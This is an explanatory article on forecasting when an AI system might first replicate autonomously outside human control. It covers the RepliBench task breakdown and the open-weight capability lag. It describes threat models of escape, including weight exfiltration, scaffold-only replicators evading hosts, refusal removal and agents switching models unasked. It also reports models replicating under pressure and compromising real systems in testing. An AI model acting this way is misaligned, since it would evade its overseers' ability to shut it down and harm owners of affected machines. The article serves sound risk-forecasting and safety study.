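# How the open-weight capability lag shapes forecasts of autonomous AI replication

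## What is being forecast, and what is an open-weight model?

Autonomous replication means an AI system getting computing power, using it to set up working copies of itself and keeping them running without human help. Computer worms have copied themselves from machine to machine for decades, but a worm follows instructions its author wrote in advance. An AI agent built on a language model could examine an unfamiliar system, work out how to break in and change its plan when something fails. The harm could range from a nuisance, such as a persistent spam bot, to costly cyberattacks, according to *RepliBench*, a test suite that the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in 2025. Such a system could also be hard to stop because defenders would have to disable every copy, as Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*.

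Forecasters try to date the first appearance of an uncontrolled self-running system, meaning a replicating AI system that no person or organisation directs or can readily shut down. This definition excludes some cases of replication, such as a model that copies itself across a few laboratory machines before a researcher switches them off. It also excludes a fleet of copies that a criminal directs day by day, although the fleet would qualify if the criminal stopped directing it and could no longer readily shut it down.

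Many forecasts of autonomous AI replication have two steps. The forecaster estimates when the best closed models, which stay on their developers' servers, will be able to replicate, and then adds the time that freely downloadable models take to catch up. Both steps depend on how the forecaster defines replicating and catching up.

### What a system has to do

An AI agent consists of a model and a scaffold. The model's parameters, or weights, are the billions of numbers that training produces, stored as ordinary (if very large) files. The scaffold is the software, instructions and memory files that turn the model into an agent. In full replication, the agent copies both the weights and the scaffold. In scaffold-only replication, it copies only the scaffold and keeps using a model that someone else hosts. This is much easier to do, but also much easier to stop, because the host can close the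 account.

In *RepliBench*, Black, Stickland and colleagues broke the capability down using fault tree analysis, a method from safety engineering. They started from the outcome, asked what a system would need to bring it about, and repeated the question until they reached tasks small enough to test. They ended with 86 tasks in 20 families, under four headings.

| Part | What the system must do | Example task |
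|---|---|---|
| Obtaining resources | Get the money or computing power to run new copies | Open an account with a cloud provider, including simulated email and text-message checks |
| Obtaining weights | Get hold of its own parameters | Copy a model's weights to another server past security of varying strength |
| Setting up copies | Install itself on new machines and start running | Deploy copies across a network, then see whether a copy can do the same |
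| Persisting | Keep its access and avoid coming back under human control | Build a system for coordinating many machines to a fixed specification |

Air and colleagues at the research group Palisade define a capable agent differently, as one that can hack a target machine, copy its own weights and scaffold there and get the model running. An agent that did this but lost every copy within the hour would meet their definition but fail the persistence part of the AISI breakdown. The AISI breakdown also doesn't require hacking, so an agent that earned money and rented its servers honestly would satisfy it.

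Testing the parts separately also limits what the results can show. AISI argues that a model that fails some of the tasks probably cannot replicate. But passing all of them would not prove that it can, because real replication combines the parts, and an error in one can make the rest fail. A system with an independent 50% chance of completing each of the four parts would complete all four about one time in sixteen. So the best model in the original tests was still far from a working replicator, even though it scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families when allowed ten attempts at each task.

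### Three dates that forecasts run together

"AI will self-replicate by 2027" could refer to the date when a model could replicate if told to, when someone or something tries, or when a system survives outside control.

The crossing date is when a class of models, closed or open-weight, first reaches the capability that replication requires. Capability here means being able to replicate when instructed to, and laboratory experiments measure little else. Air and colleagues distinguish capability from propensity, which is whether a system seeks to replicate at all, and set out to measure only capability. They told their agents to break into a machine and copy a model onto it. Each target had one common, easily exploited weakness and no defences behind it, so success shows that a model is capable of an easy version of replication.

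An attempt is a separate event. Air and colleagues describe two ways it could come about: people deliberately release a self-copying agent, or an agent starts replicating on its own initiative. Either could happen well after the crossing date, or well before it, since an enthusiast could launch a hopeless attempt with a weak model. Air and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which more than half of the language models tried to replicate under operational pressure, and AISI suspects that models in the wild may mainly lack the ability to replicate, not the motivation. A model's inclinations matter less if anyone can download it, because one willing person is enough to start an attempt.

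The definition of an uncontrolled self-running system depends on survival. If a cloud provider deletes an escaped copy the next morning, replication has happened, but it would be odd to say that the forecast event has. AISI's phrase is "for extended periods", which a forecaster has to turn into a number of days or months. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, made a similar distinction in 2024. According to Air and colleagues, METR treats agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown as a separate class of threat in its "rogue replication" threat model.

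These dates constrain each other only loosely. No system can survive outside control before some model is capable of it, but survival could come long after capability if attempts are rare or defenders are good. The number of attempts matters a great deal. If each serious attempt had a 1% chance of lasting, and attempts were independent, a hundred attempts would give a 63% chance that at least one lasted (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Adding a catch-up time to the closed models' crossing date gives only the crossing date for open-weight models. A forecaster who treats that as the date when a system survives outside control is assuming, usually without saying so, that attempts follow at once and that defenders fail.

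### Open-weight models, closed models and the lag between them

Who can make an attempt depends largely on who holds the weights. Open-weight models, such as Alibaba's Qwen, are those whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Many are not strictly open source, because their developers keep the training data and code private. Once a developer releases the weights, it cannot recall them, monitor their use or stop anyone from retraining the model to comply with harmful requests.

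A closed model's parameters stay with its developer, and others use the model through the developer's service. Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models mostly work this way, so the companies can monitor requests, refuse them and cut off customers. A closed model could replicate in full only after weight exfiltration, the unauthorised copying of its parameters out of the developer's systems, by people or by the model. In Air and colleagues' experiment, the Claude and GPT agents could not reach their own weights, so the researchers had them install an open-weight Qwen model instead. This tests the agents' skill well enough, but the model running on the new machine is different from the one that installed it.

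The frontier is the highest capability that any model has reached by a given date. Unless a forecaster specifies otherwise, it is safest to count only publicly released closed models. Developers have stronger models in preparation, so the true frontier is usually somewhat higher. The capability lag is the time between when the first closed model reaches a given level and when the first open-weight model does.

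For example, OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024. It was an early "reasoning" model, one that works through a problem at length before answering, and it set new highs on several benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models). On 20 January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of its own reasoning model, R1, which reached several of the same scores. The lag at those levels was about 4.3 months.

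The lag depends on the test and the level of performance being compared, so the 4.3-month figure does not apply to everything. The online analysis *Is the gap between open and closed models growing* reports that R1 did not catch up with the closed reasoning models on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning programming tasks. Eleven months after o1-preview, no other open-weight model had caught up with that advance either.

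The lag also depends on the date from which it is viewed. In January 2025, the 4.3 months were a backward-looking lag, the time since closed models were at the level of the best open-weight model. A forward-looking lag is the time open-weight models will take to reach today's closed frontier. The same 4.3 months were the forward-looking lag in September 2024, but nobody could have known that figure on the day OpenAI released o1-preview. Forecasts require the forward-looking lag, while measurements provide the backward-looking one, so using the measured lag in a forecast assumes that open-weight models will keep catching up at the same pace.

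A lag in months also differs from a score gap, which is the difference in benchmark points between the best closed and best open-weight models on the same date. Since January 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has found an average score gap of 8 points on its general capability index and an average lag of four months. The lag is longer for hacking skills, at six to seven months, according to the October 2026 finding listed on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page. Points do not convert into months at a fixed rate, because the frontier moves faster in some periods than in others.

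Replication is a long task, and many benchmarks consist of short questions, so there is interest in measuring a model's time horizon. This is the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds at about half of the tasks that would take a skilled person two hours, though the model may need only ten minutes. A 50% success rate is a modest standard for a system whose copies have to keep working with nobody there to restart them.

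### How developers' policies have treated replication

Anthropic and OpenAI both once wrote replication into the rules that govern their own models, and both have since given it a smaller place.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy ties safeguards to levels of capability. In the first version, from September 2023, "early signs of autonomous self-replication ability" helped to define ASL-3, which brings stricter security and stricter limits on use, as quoted by commenters on the forum post *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*. Air and colleagues report that the October 2024 revision made replication a "checkpoint" that did not require ASL-3. The wording in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) is weaker still. Its checkpoint is the ability to do a wide range of software tasks that take two to eight hours, and it mentions replication only in brackets, as an example of another capability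 that might deserve attention.

In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with what it calls a comprehensive rewrite (Anthropic, 2026). The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (Anthropic, 2026) that took effect on 8 July has four thresholds, none of which is for replication: help with known types of chemical and biological weapons, help with novel ones, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research. The company still assesses the danger, though. A risk report it published in early 2026 has a section on "Self-exfiltration and autonomous operation", one of eight numbered pathways in its analysis of what a misaligned model might do.

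OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) listed "model autonomy" as one of four tracked risks and rated a model Critical, the top level, if it could "profitably survive and replicate in the wild" with minimal instruction. The framework barred further development of any model that remained at that level after safeguards. Sixteen months later, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025) moved "Autonomous Replication and Adaptation" to a list of research categories. OpenAI said its threat models for this risk were not yet mature enough for the scrutiny that tracked categories receive, and did not claim that the capability was far off.

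The 2025 definition is also much narrower than the event that forecasters have in mind. It covers replication "when explicitly instructed, or at its own initiative", but only if the illegal acts involved add up to severe harm, which OpenAI sets at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It excludes replication that draws on capabilities OpenAI tracks elsewhere, such as hacking. Air and colleagues are right that replication by itself no longer holds up a release. But a release would still be held up if the model could spread by breaking into reasonably well-defended systems without human help, because such a model would meet OpenAI's cybersecurity threshold.

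The change makes forecasters more dependent on outside groups such as AISI and Palisade for evidence on replication. This is because OpenAI commits to measuring tracked capabilities at each deployment the framework covers, but makes no such commitment for research categories.

The 2025 text may change. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document from May 2026 written to meet legal requirements, includes in its top tier for loss of control a model that can acquire resources "against active countermeasures", although OpenAI describes most of those tiers as exploratory. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company would revise the Preparedness Framework, citing an incident involving the model-sharing company Hugging Face and early evidence that its coming Astra model might reach the Critical level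 in cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described the revision as already under way. OpenAI's announcement covered monitoring, alignment and security, but did not say whether replication would return to the tracked list.

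## Why do the forecasts follow open-weight models?

Forecasters who follow open-weight models expect a weaker model that anyone can run to start replicating outside human control before a stronger one that its developer keeps private. Closed models are more capable, but replication also requires a copy of the model, and someone who wanted to release a closed model would not have one.

### What a release gives away

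An open-weight agent can download its own weights instead of stealing them. For a closed model, that part of the UK AI Security Institute's breakdown means getting very large files past a company's security. Copies of an open-weight agent can also download their weights. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) describes a self-copying program that could either carry its weights along or download them again from a public site.

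Developers train their models to refuse harmful requests, but anyone who has the weights can train the refusals out again. Sarah A's *The AI in APT* cites a *Financial Times* report that a freely available tool removed the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes. That account is second-hand and concerns dangerous questions, not self-copying. But any refusal to replicate would be stored in the same weights and would probably be no harder to remove. Forecasters can therefore count only on an open-weight model's lack of skill, not its good behaviour, to keep it from replicating.

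People can also run an open-weight model on their own machines, without the company oversight that comes with using Claude or GPT through the developer's service. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) tested a worm inside an isolated network. The worm ran an open-weight model on the machines it took over, which made refusals and usage limits "structurally irrelevant". Because the infected machines shared the reasoning, removing any one of them would not have stopped the spread.

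A developer can't undo the release of a model's weights. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, examines fifteen developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI, and rates five of them almost impossible to reverse. Two of the five are the release of catastrophically dangerous models and the release of autonomous ones. The weights of the top open models come to about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, and nobody can prove that every copy has been deleted. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs (the chips that do most AI computing), but running it takes only a few, so a government trying to contain a released model would have to monitor small clusters of chips as well as large data centres.

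Barnett thinks the authorities might still stop the weights from spreading further if only a limited group had them. For a dangerous system that was already replicating, he cites a RAND report on shutting down the global internet or disabling electronics with high-altitude electromagnetic pulses, but he thinks even those measures might fail. He also acknowledges that some replicators might spread widely while being far from able to cause large-scale harm. These would still count in a forecast of when autonomous replication first appears.

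Released weights can also become more dangerous over time, because people keep finding better ways to use them. Guan and colleagues recount that earlier evaluations had dismissed models small enough for a single GPU as too weak to be a serious replication threat. Their own small model did much better once they gave it a scaffold that supplied the technical facts it lacked. A developer who finds before release that a model can't replicate has tested it only with the scaffolds available at the time, and can't take the weights back when someone builds a better one.

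Open-weight models also increase the number of people who could try to start an autonomous replication. Only some of a developer's staff, and perhaps a few very capable thieves, can get hold of a closed model's weights. If a million people could run a capable open-weight model and one in 100,000 wanted to set it loose, there would be ten attempts. Nobody knows the true figures, but such people exist. In April 2023 an anonymous developer gave a primitive agent called ChaosGPT the goal of destroying humanity, and it failed because it wasn't capable enough. Air and colleagues think that even people with few resources may soon be able to deploy self-replicating agents, and some of the scaffolds that would help them are also open source. The cost of hardware will rule out many of them, since the largest open-weight models don't run on a home computer.

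### Four routes to an uncontrolled system

All of this shortens the time between capability and a serious attempt. But an uncontrolled self-running system could also arise in other ways, and a forecast based only on open-weight models assumes that none of them will produce one sooner.

| Route | What has to go right for it | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| A person launches an open-weight agent | The agent can find computing power, copy itself and last, and the person stops directing it | The person, while a stop control still works; owners of the machines it occupies |
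| An open-weight agent slips its operator's control | The agent has the same skills and starts spreading unasked, and the operator doesn't notice in time | The operator, early on; after that, the machines' owners |
| A closed model's weights get out | A thief, an insider or the model itself gets the files past the developer's security, and someone or something finds hardware to run them | The developer, before the files leave; the authorities, while few people hold them |
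| An agent copies only its scaffold and uses a hosted model | The agent gets servers, accounts and money, and its requests pass for ordinary ones | The model's host; server and payment companies |

A careful builder who launches an agent can keep a way to contain its copies, as Guan and colleagues did, so the launch alone doesn't bring about the forecast event. The system becomes uncontrolled only when its launcher leaves it running without such a control, or finds that the control no longer works. After that, defence is up to the owners of the machines it occupies, and each can clean or unplug only their own.

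Zhou and Freeman, who work at Anthropic, consider replicators on cheap household devices that few owners inspect, such as off-brand Android TV boxes. They expect such a replicator to be hard to shut down but possibly slow, with a doubling time of days. If it doubled every three days, a single copy would take a month to become a thousand. That is slow for a computer worm and would give defenders some time to react.

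An agent could also keep running after the job its operator gave it has ended. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) treats this as a failure to manage the agent's life cycle, in which an organisation believes it has decommissioned its agents but copies keep using resources and taking actions that outsiders can trace to the organisation. The operator is in the best position to stop this, but only if it knows what its agents can access.

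Operators do get that wrong. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), Anthropic told Claude that it was working in a simulated environment with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with a partner left the environment connected, and the models treated real systems as part of the exercise. These were closed models without their usual safeguards, and the incident involved break-ins, not replication. To spread this way, an open-weight agent would also have to start copying itself without being asked, so its inclinations matter far more than when a person launches it to replicate.

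Weight exfiltration would remove the need to wait for open-weight models, because the stolen model could be the best in the world. But stealing it would be difficult because the developer can concentrate its defences in one place. In 2023 the weights of Meta's LLaMA model leaked online about a week after the company began sharing them with approved researchers, although Meta guarded them much less closely than a company would guard its most valuable model today. Goedecke, in *Powerful AIs might escape containment by releasing themselves as open-weight models*, suggests that a closed model could also publish its own weights and then spread by being useful enough that people pay to run it. The copies wouldn't need to remember escaping or coordinate with each other. The capability lag for that model would shrink to the time the leak took.

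A closed-model agent might also install an open-weight model instead of copying its own weights, as some agents did in Air and colleagues' experiment. The developer's security around the closed model's weights doesn't prevent this, but the new copy is only as capable as the open-weight model it runs on.

### Could an agent that copies only its files come first?

The strongest argument against waiting for open-weight models dates from March 2026 and concerns "personality self-replicators". It starts from OpenClaw, free software that gives an AI agent access to everything on a user's computer. OpenClaw agents differ from one another in a handful of text files that hold their character, instructions and memories, about 50 kilobytes per agent. The rest of the software is available to anyone, and a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI can host the model.

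Over a slow home connection of 10 megabits a second, the agent's files would upload in about 0.04 seconds, while a terabyte of weights would take more than nine days. To make a working copy, the agent has to put its files on another server and start the software there, and the argument is that models could already do both in early 2026. The copy needs no GPUs of its own. Some hosting is free, and some users give their agents a means of payment. Over time, though, a lineage of agents would probably have to raise money by working, asking for donations or running scams.

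Agents of this kind could then evolve, even if nobody intends it. They edit their own files, so copies differ, and the copies that are better at lasting and spreading become more common. Unlike computer viruses and chain letters, which also spread by selection, these agents can examine their own failures and rewrite themselves, up to the limits of the model they use.

An agent that copies only its scaffold, not the model weights, could use the best public closed model from the day of its release, so the open-weight capability lag doesn't apply to it. If a forecast counts such agents as autonomous replication, adding several months for open-weight models to catch up makes the predicted date too late.

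The argument faced practical objections from the start. Agents tended to ask permission before doing anything consequential, the better closed models were expensive to run, and many websites could detect bots. In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report 2026* listed identity checks for cloud computing among the key steps that models could not reliably complete. Models have improved since, so these obstacles may not last. Even the argument's author put the chance of serious harm from such agents in 2026 below 20%, excluding scams that people start.

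A more lasting objection is that the company hosting the model can cut the agent off. In early 2026 only a few companies offered models good enough to keep such an agent going, which gave them a great deal of power over it. But a company has to find the agent before it can cut it off. Model providers together process tens of trillions of tokens (roughly, pieces of words) a day, much of it from legitimate automated agents that also rent servers and open accounts. A provider could identify every copy of the agent by a phrase that appeared in all their files, but copies that kept rewriting their files would be harder to recognise.

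An agent that loses one model might also find another. *Irregular AI lab spots agents switching models without humans instruction* (Collins, 2026) reports that the testing company Irregular had seen agents do this without being asked. This weakens the objection but doesn't defeat it, because if only three or four companies own suitable models, those companies can share what they know about a troublesome agent and all block it.

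An agent that a provider can readily disable by closing some accounts isn't an uncontrolled self-running system, however many copies it has made, so it wouldn't count as the first appearance of one. It would count if it hid well enough that providers kept failing to find it. Early outbreaks of scaffold-only replication could easily be widely reported without meeting this definition.

Better open-weight models would make AI agents harder to control through the companies that run proprietary models. Many companies can host the same open-weight model, including some that do little to vet their customers, and an agent with access to enough hardware can run it without any host. In February 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic wrote in *Import AI 443* about Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. He said that once open-weight models can support such agents, "your ability to control these agents via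 proprietary platforms drops to zero". One popular Moltbook post described how it felt to switch from Claude Opus 4.5 to Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model. People may well have prompted that post, but such a switch is ordinary, since the agent's files can stay as they are when the model changes.

Once an agent can run a good enough open-weight model itself, the distinction between copying a scaffold and copying a whole system starts to blur. Such an agent is harder to shut down, so its lineage should do better, although lighter agents may still thrive on cheap servers that can't run a large model. The March 2026 argument also has some force even if providers cut off every early outbreak of scaffold-only replication, because agents with practice at finding servers and money may already exist by the time a good enough open-weight model arrives. That would shorten the wait between the open-weight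 crossing date and the first system to survive outside control.

### The argument over AI 2027

Some of the best-known scenarios of the near future barely mention open-weight models, which is odd if they matter this much. *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, follows a few companies and governments to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, within about three years. *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models …*, a 2025 forum post that objects to leaving open models out of such scenarios, notes that *AI 2027* uses the term "open source" only once, in an aside.

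The post's author assumes a lag of about a year, which was Epoch AI's estimate at the time. In the scenario, the leading company finds in February 2028 that its model can plan the creation and release of mirror life, artificial organisms that would probably destroy the biosphere. With a one-year lag, anyone should be able to download a model with the same ability by February 2029. The author asks why a rogue AI with 2027's best capabilities is terrifying in the scenario's 2027 but goes unmentioned in its 2028, when people could run one without safeguards or deliberately give it control.

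Kokotajlo replied in the comments, saying more than once that he wasn't confident. He accepted that a minor lab might release the equivalent of the February 2027 model in 2028, though he thought the obvious risks might prevent it. He argued that by then an "army of superintelligences" would be working in the economy and the military. They would probably discover a terrorist group building a weapon, and would know how to limit the damage if they missed one. The author answered that many AI researchers don't find it obvious that a one-year lag makes a model irrelevant, and asked for evidence. Kokotajlo pointed to the speed of progress that *AI 2027* assumes.

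The danger from year-old models depends mainly on how fast AI improves. If it improves as fast as in the scenario, those models will face far more capable opponents. If progress is slower, last year's best model will be almost as dangerous as when it was new, and far more people will be able to misuse it.

The same author had already criticised a related view, common among the safety researchers they met in 2024, that loss of control is mainly a problem for the leading labs. On this view, the labs' models will stay well ahead of open ones, and the labs will see trouble first and warn everyone else. The author doubted that companies under commercial pressure would reliably warn others, or that every other developer would stop releasing weights if they did. Governments would then have only the length of the lag to agree on restrictions and enforce them worldwide. One reply argued that controlling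 the leading labs' models is still worthwhile even if other people run uncontrolled ones, because the controlled models can help defend against the others and compete with them for resources.

These disputes are mostly about harm. Kokotajlo did not dispute that a dangerous open-weight model might arrive about a year after its closed equivalent, but argued that it wouldn't matter much by then. A later variant of his scenario, the Rogue Replication Timeline, gives escaped agents a larger role. An escaped agent might do negligible harm if superintelligent defenders confined it to a few forgotten servers, but it would still be an uncontrolled, self-running system if they couldn't readily remove it.

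Stronger defences would delay the first appearance only if they were in place before open-weight models could replicate and kept every attempt from lasting. It seems more likely that the models will be able to replicate first. Zhou and Freeman's experiments in October 2026 suggested that small models might be months away from replicating on household devices. The first serious attempts would then meet today's defences, which are security software, hosting companies and people who notice something odd and unplug the machine. Those defences have a mixed record even against ordinary malware. In 2021, police from eight countries seized the servers behind a program called Emotet, but it was spreading again within a year.

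## How far behind closed models are open-weight models?

Estimates from 2026 put the best open-weight models about two to ten months behind the best closed ones in general ability. The shorter estimates come mostly from public benchmarks, and the longer ones from tests whose questions developers can't easily see. If a forecaster adds the lag to the date when closed models are expected to cross a replication threshold, the choice of estimate can move the result by more than half a year.

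Researchers measure the lag in two main ways. They can combine many benchmarks into one scale and find when closed models first reached an open-weight model's score. Or they can measure, on each benchmark separately, how long open-weight models took to match each level closed models had reached.

### Combining benchmarks into one scale

Few benchmarks stay useful for long. Most models score near zero on a very hard new test, and a few years later they may all score near 100%. In both cases, it is hard to tell from the scores which model is better. To address this, Epoch AI combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

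The index assumes an S-shaped relationship between a model's general capability and its score on any one benchmark:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and s is how steeply scores rise as capability increases. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.2, a model at 158 would score 83%. Models at 175 and 183 are also eight points apart, but both would score above 99%, so the benchmark would hardly separate them.

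A computer estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by finding the values that best match all the recorded scores. Models with results on both old and new benchmarks link the two ends of the scale. A model needs results on at least four benchmarks to get a general score. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

New results change the index's fit, so a model's score can change even when nobody has retested it. In Epoch AI's October 2025 data, OpenAI's o3 scored about 144 and the May 2025 version of DeepSeek's R1 about 140. By May 2026, their scores were 147 and 142. The gap between them barely changed, but o3's gap to GPT-5 shrank from about six points to less than three. Score gaps from different editions of the index are therefore only roughly comparable, and a lag in months is safer to compare over time.

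To calculate the lag, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026 and looked for the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better than that model. To test for significance, it randomly resampled the benchmark scores many times and refitted the index each time. If the open-weight model scored higher in at least 5% of these refits, Epoch AI counted it as having plausibly caught up.

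The average lag by this rule was four months. The rule favors open-weight models, because one that beats its closed counterpart in only one refit out of ten counts as level with it but is probably still weaker. When Epoch AI instead required the open-weight model's best-estimate score to be higher, the average lag rose to six months.

Epoch AI's estimate of the score gap also supports the longer lag. The gap averaged 8 points over the same period, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate closed models take about seven months to gain 8 points. Six months is therefore a better central estimate for a forecast than the headline figure of four.

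### One lag worked through

The Chinese company Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026. The model scores 151.60 in Epoch AI's table. The first closed model to score higher appears to be Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which came out on 18 November 2025 and scored 153.45. The lag is 153 days, or about five months.

The best closed model on 20 April was GPT-5.4 Pro, at 157.73, so the score gap that day was 6.1 points. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, at 159.35, and the gap grew to almost 8 points. The lag grew by only three days, because the date when closed models first passed 151.60 stayed the same.

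The lag grows by a day each day until a better open-weight model arrives, so measuring it only on the days open-weight models are released shows it at its smallest. If no open-weight model had passed Kimi K2.6 by 28 May, the last day of Epoch AI's period, the lag would have been 191 days, more than six months.

The scores are also uncertain. The interval for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3 and the one for Gemini 3 Pro from 150.8 to 161.4, so they mostly overlap. Kimi's lag would be more than eight months if its score were 1.6 points lower, because GPT-5 had already reached 150.00 in August 2025. It would be about two and a half months if the score were 4 points higher, because the first closed models at that level date from February 2026. Some of this uncertainty affects both models in the same way, which is why Epoch AI compares them within each refit instead of checking whether their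 intervals overlap. Even so, the lag for one pair of models is a rough figure, and the average over several months is more reliable.

### Timing each level separately

The threshold method measures the time between a closed model first reaching a given score on a benchmark and an open-weight model reaching the same score. An analysis from May 2026 applied this method to 17 benchmarks, in most cases at every 5% of the score, and got about 110 usable lags.

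Suppose closed models reach 60% on a benchmark in January and 70% in April, and an open-weight model scores 72% in September. The lag is eight months at the 60% level and five months at the 70% level. The threshold method counts both lags, while comparing the open-weight model only with the first closed model that did as well gives roughly the shorter one.

Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model, in July 2024. TIME reported that it took about 16 months to match the first version of GPT-4, while Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put the same model just 71 days behind. The figures can both be right because they have different starting points. The 16 months run from GPT-4's release, but Llama 3.1 had passed GPT-4's level, and closed models had reached Llama 3.1's level only in May 2024.

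The May 2026 analysis also reports a lag of about ten months for Kimi K2.5 on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning. Kimi K2.5 was the first open-weight model to reach a level that closed models had passed about ten months earlier, but it wasn't ten months behind the frontier.

The method works best when a benchmark has results for every important model, but most benchmarks don't. The researchers dropped a level if an untested model had probably reached it first and would have changed the lag substantially. They had Claude Opus 4.7 make these judgements, then overruled it in several cases, each time to keep a data point it had rejected. They also counted each pair of models only once per benchmark, even if the pair accounted for several levels.

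Open-weight models were roughly four to six months behind closed models on the nine public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on the eight private ones, whose questions are not openly available. The lag was shortest around the release of DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025 and had grown since on both kinds of test. The two groups have no benchmarks in common, so the growth is less likely to be due to the researchers' choice of tests.

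### The estimates since 2024

In November 2024, TIME reported Epoch AI's finding that the best open models were about a year behind closed ones. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper on policy for open-weight models, gives the range as 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. A year after the TIME report, Epoch AI found an average lag of three months for January 2023 to October 2025. Because that period includes the one behind the earlier estimate, most of the drop can't be due to progress since November 2024. The earlier report compared performance on particular tasks, while the later one used the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

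The average for early 2026 was slightly longer, at four months. Other people have since made estimates with different data, several of them using results from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently and publishes its own combined indexes. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) charts only the 23 open-weight models, out of 324, that beat every earlier one. For each, it finds the first closed model that scored at least as high. *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) makes a similar calculation for 18 separate measures. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, ran most of the tests themselves, as did the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026).

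| When in 2026 | Source | Tests | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–May | Epoch AI | ECI | 4 months on average, or 6 by the stricter rule |
| May | Analysis of 17 benchmarks | Nine public, eight private | 4–6 months public, 8–10 private |
| May | CAISI | Nine benchmarks in five fields | About 8 months for DeepSeek V4 Pro |
| June | yaroslavvb | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 3.4 months for GLM-5.2 |
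| June | Dborin | Average of 18 measures | Just under 5 months |
| August | Cloutier and colleagues | Four tests of work by AI agents | 4.8 months for Kimi K2.6, 6 for GLM-5.2 |
| December | Raschka | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro |

In the newest estimate, from 3 December, the best open-weight model was 93 days behind closed models. That model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337 on an index where Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368. When Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, the model was 64 days behind Claude Fable 5.1, the first closed model at its level. The lag then grew because no better open-weight model came out. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind, so the short lag currently depends on Chinese developers.

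Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. This gap isn't a substitute for the open-weight lag, because some Chinese models are closed and the best open-weight models early in that period were often American. In the May 2026 analysis, counting only Chinese open-weight models made little difference to the lag after July 2024 but lengthened it a lot before then.

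The estimates don't show clearly whether the lag is growing or shrinking. It grew after January 2025 on the 17 benchmarks, but on yaroslavvb's chart it fell from almost ten months in December 2024 to between two and three and a half months. Much of that fall may come from the chart's index. The index applies today's hard tests to every model, and yaroslavvb warns that this makes the ranking of the oldest, lowest-scoring models unreliable. The ten-month figure is for DeepSeek V3, which the chart matches with Claude 3 Opus from early 2024. On the ECI, V3 was ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a later model, and seems to have been only three and a half months behind.

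For this reason, Cloutier and colleagues argue against using one set of benchmarks for the whole history. They divide it into three eras, each with its own tests, and measure how long open models took to match the closed model that began the era. For reasoning models, which began with o1-preview, it took 8.5 months. For models built to work as agents, it took 4.8 months if the era began with Claude Opus 4.5 and 6 months if it began with GPT-5.2. They conclude that the time halves with each era, but three eras are weak evidence for a trend, and 6 months isn't close to half of 8.5.

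Dborin's article shows how a trend line can mislead. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, the lag had been shrinking since mid-2024, and a straight line fitted to the data reached zero on 3 December 2026. Dborin didn't believe this projection, because the average lag across all 18 measures had stayed almost flat at just under five months. On 3 December 2026, Raschka found open-weight models three months behind closed ones.

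### Why the estimates differ

Estimates of how far DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, lags behind closed models range from about two to eight months. DeepSeek's own test results put it level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, about two months behind, and yaroslavvb's chart shows a lag of 2.2 months. CAISI found that it performed like GPT-5, which was then about eight months old.

Like the ECI, CAISI's method estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each benchmark task together. The two differ mainly in the tests they use. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of science questions, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 90% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 91%. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI built and has not published, DeepSeek scored 44% and Claude scored 60%. On a restricted set of ARC-AGI-2 questions, DeepSeek scored 46% and Claude scored 63%. CAISI committed to its list of benchmarks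 in advance, so it couldn't have picked the ones on which DeepSeek did badly.

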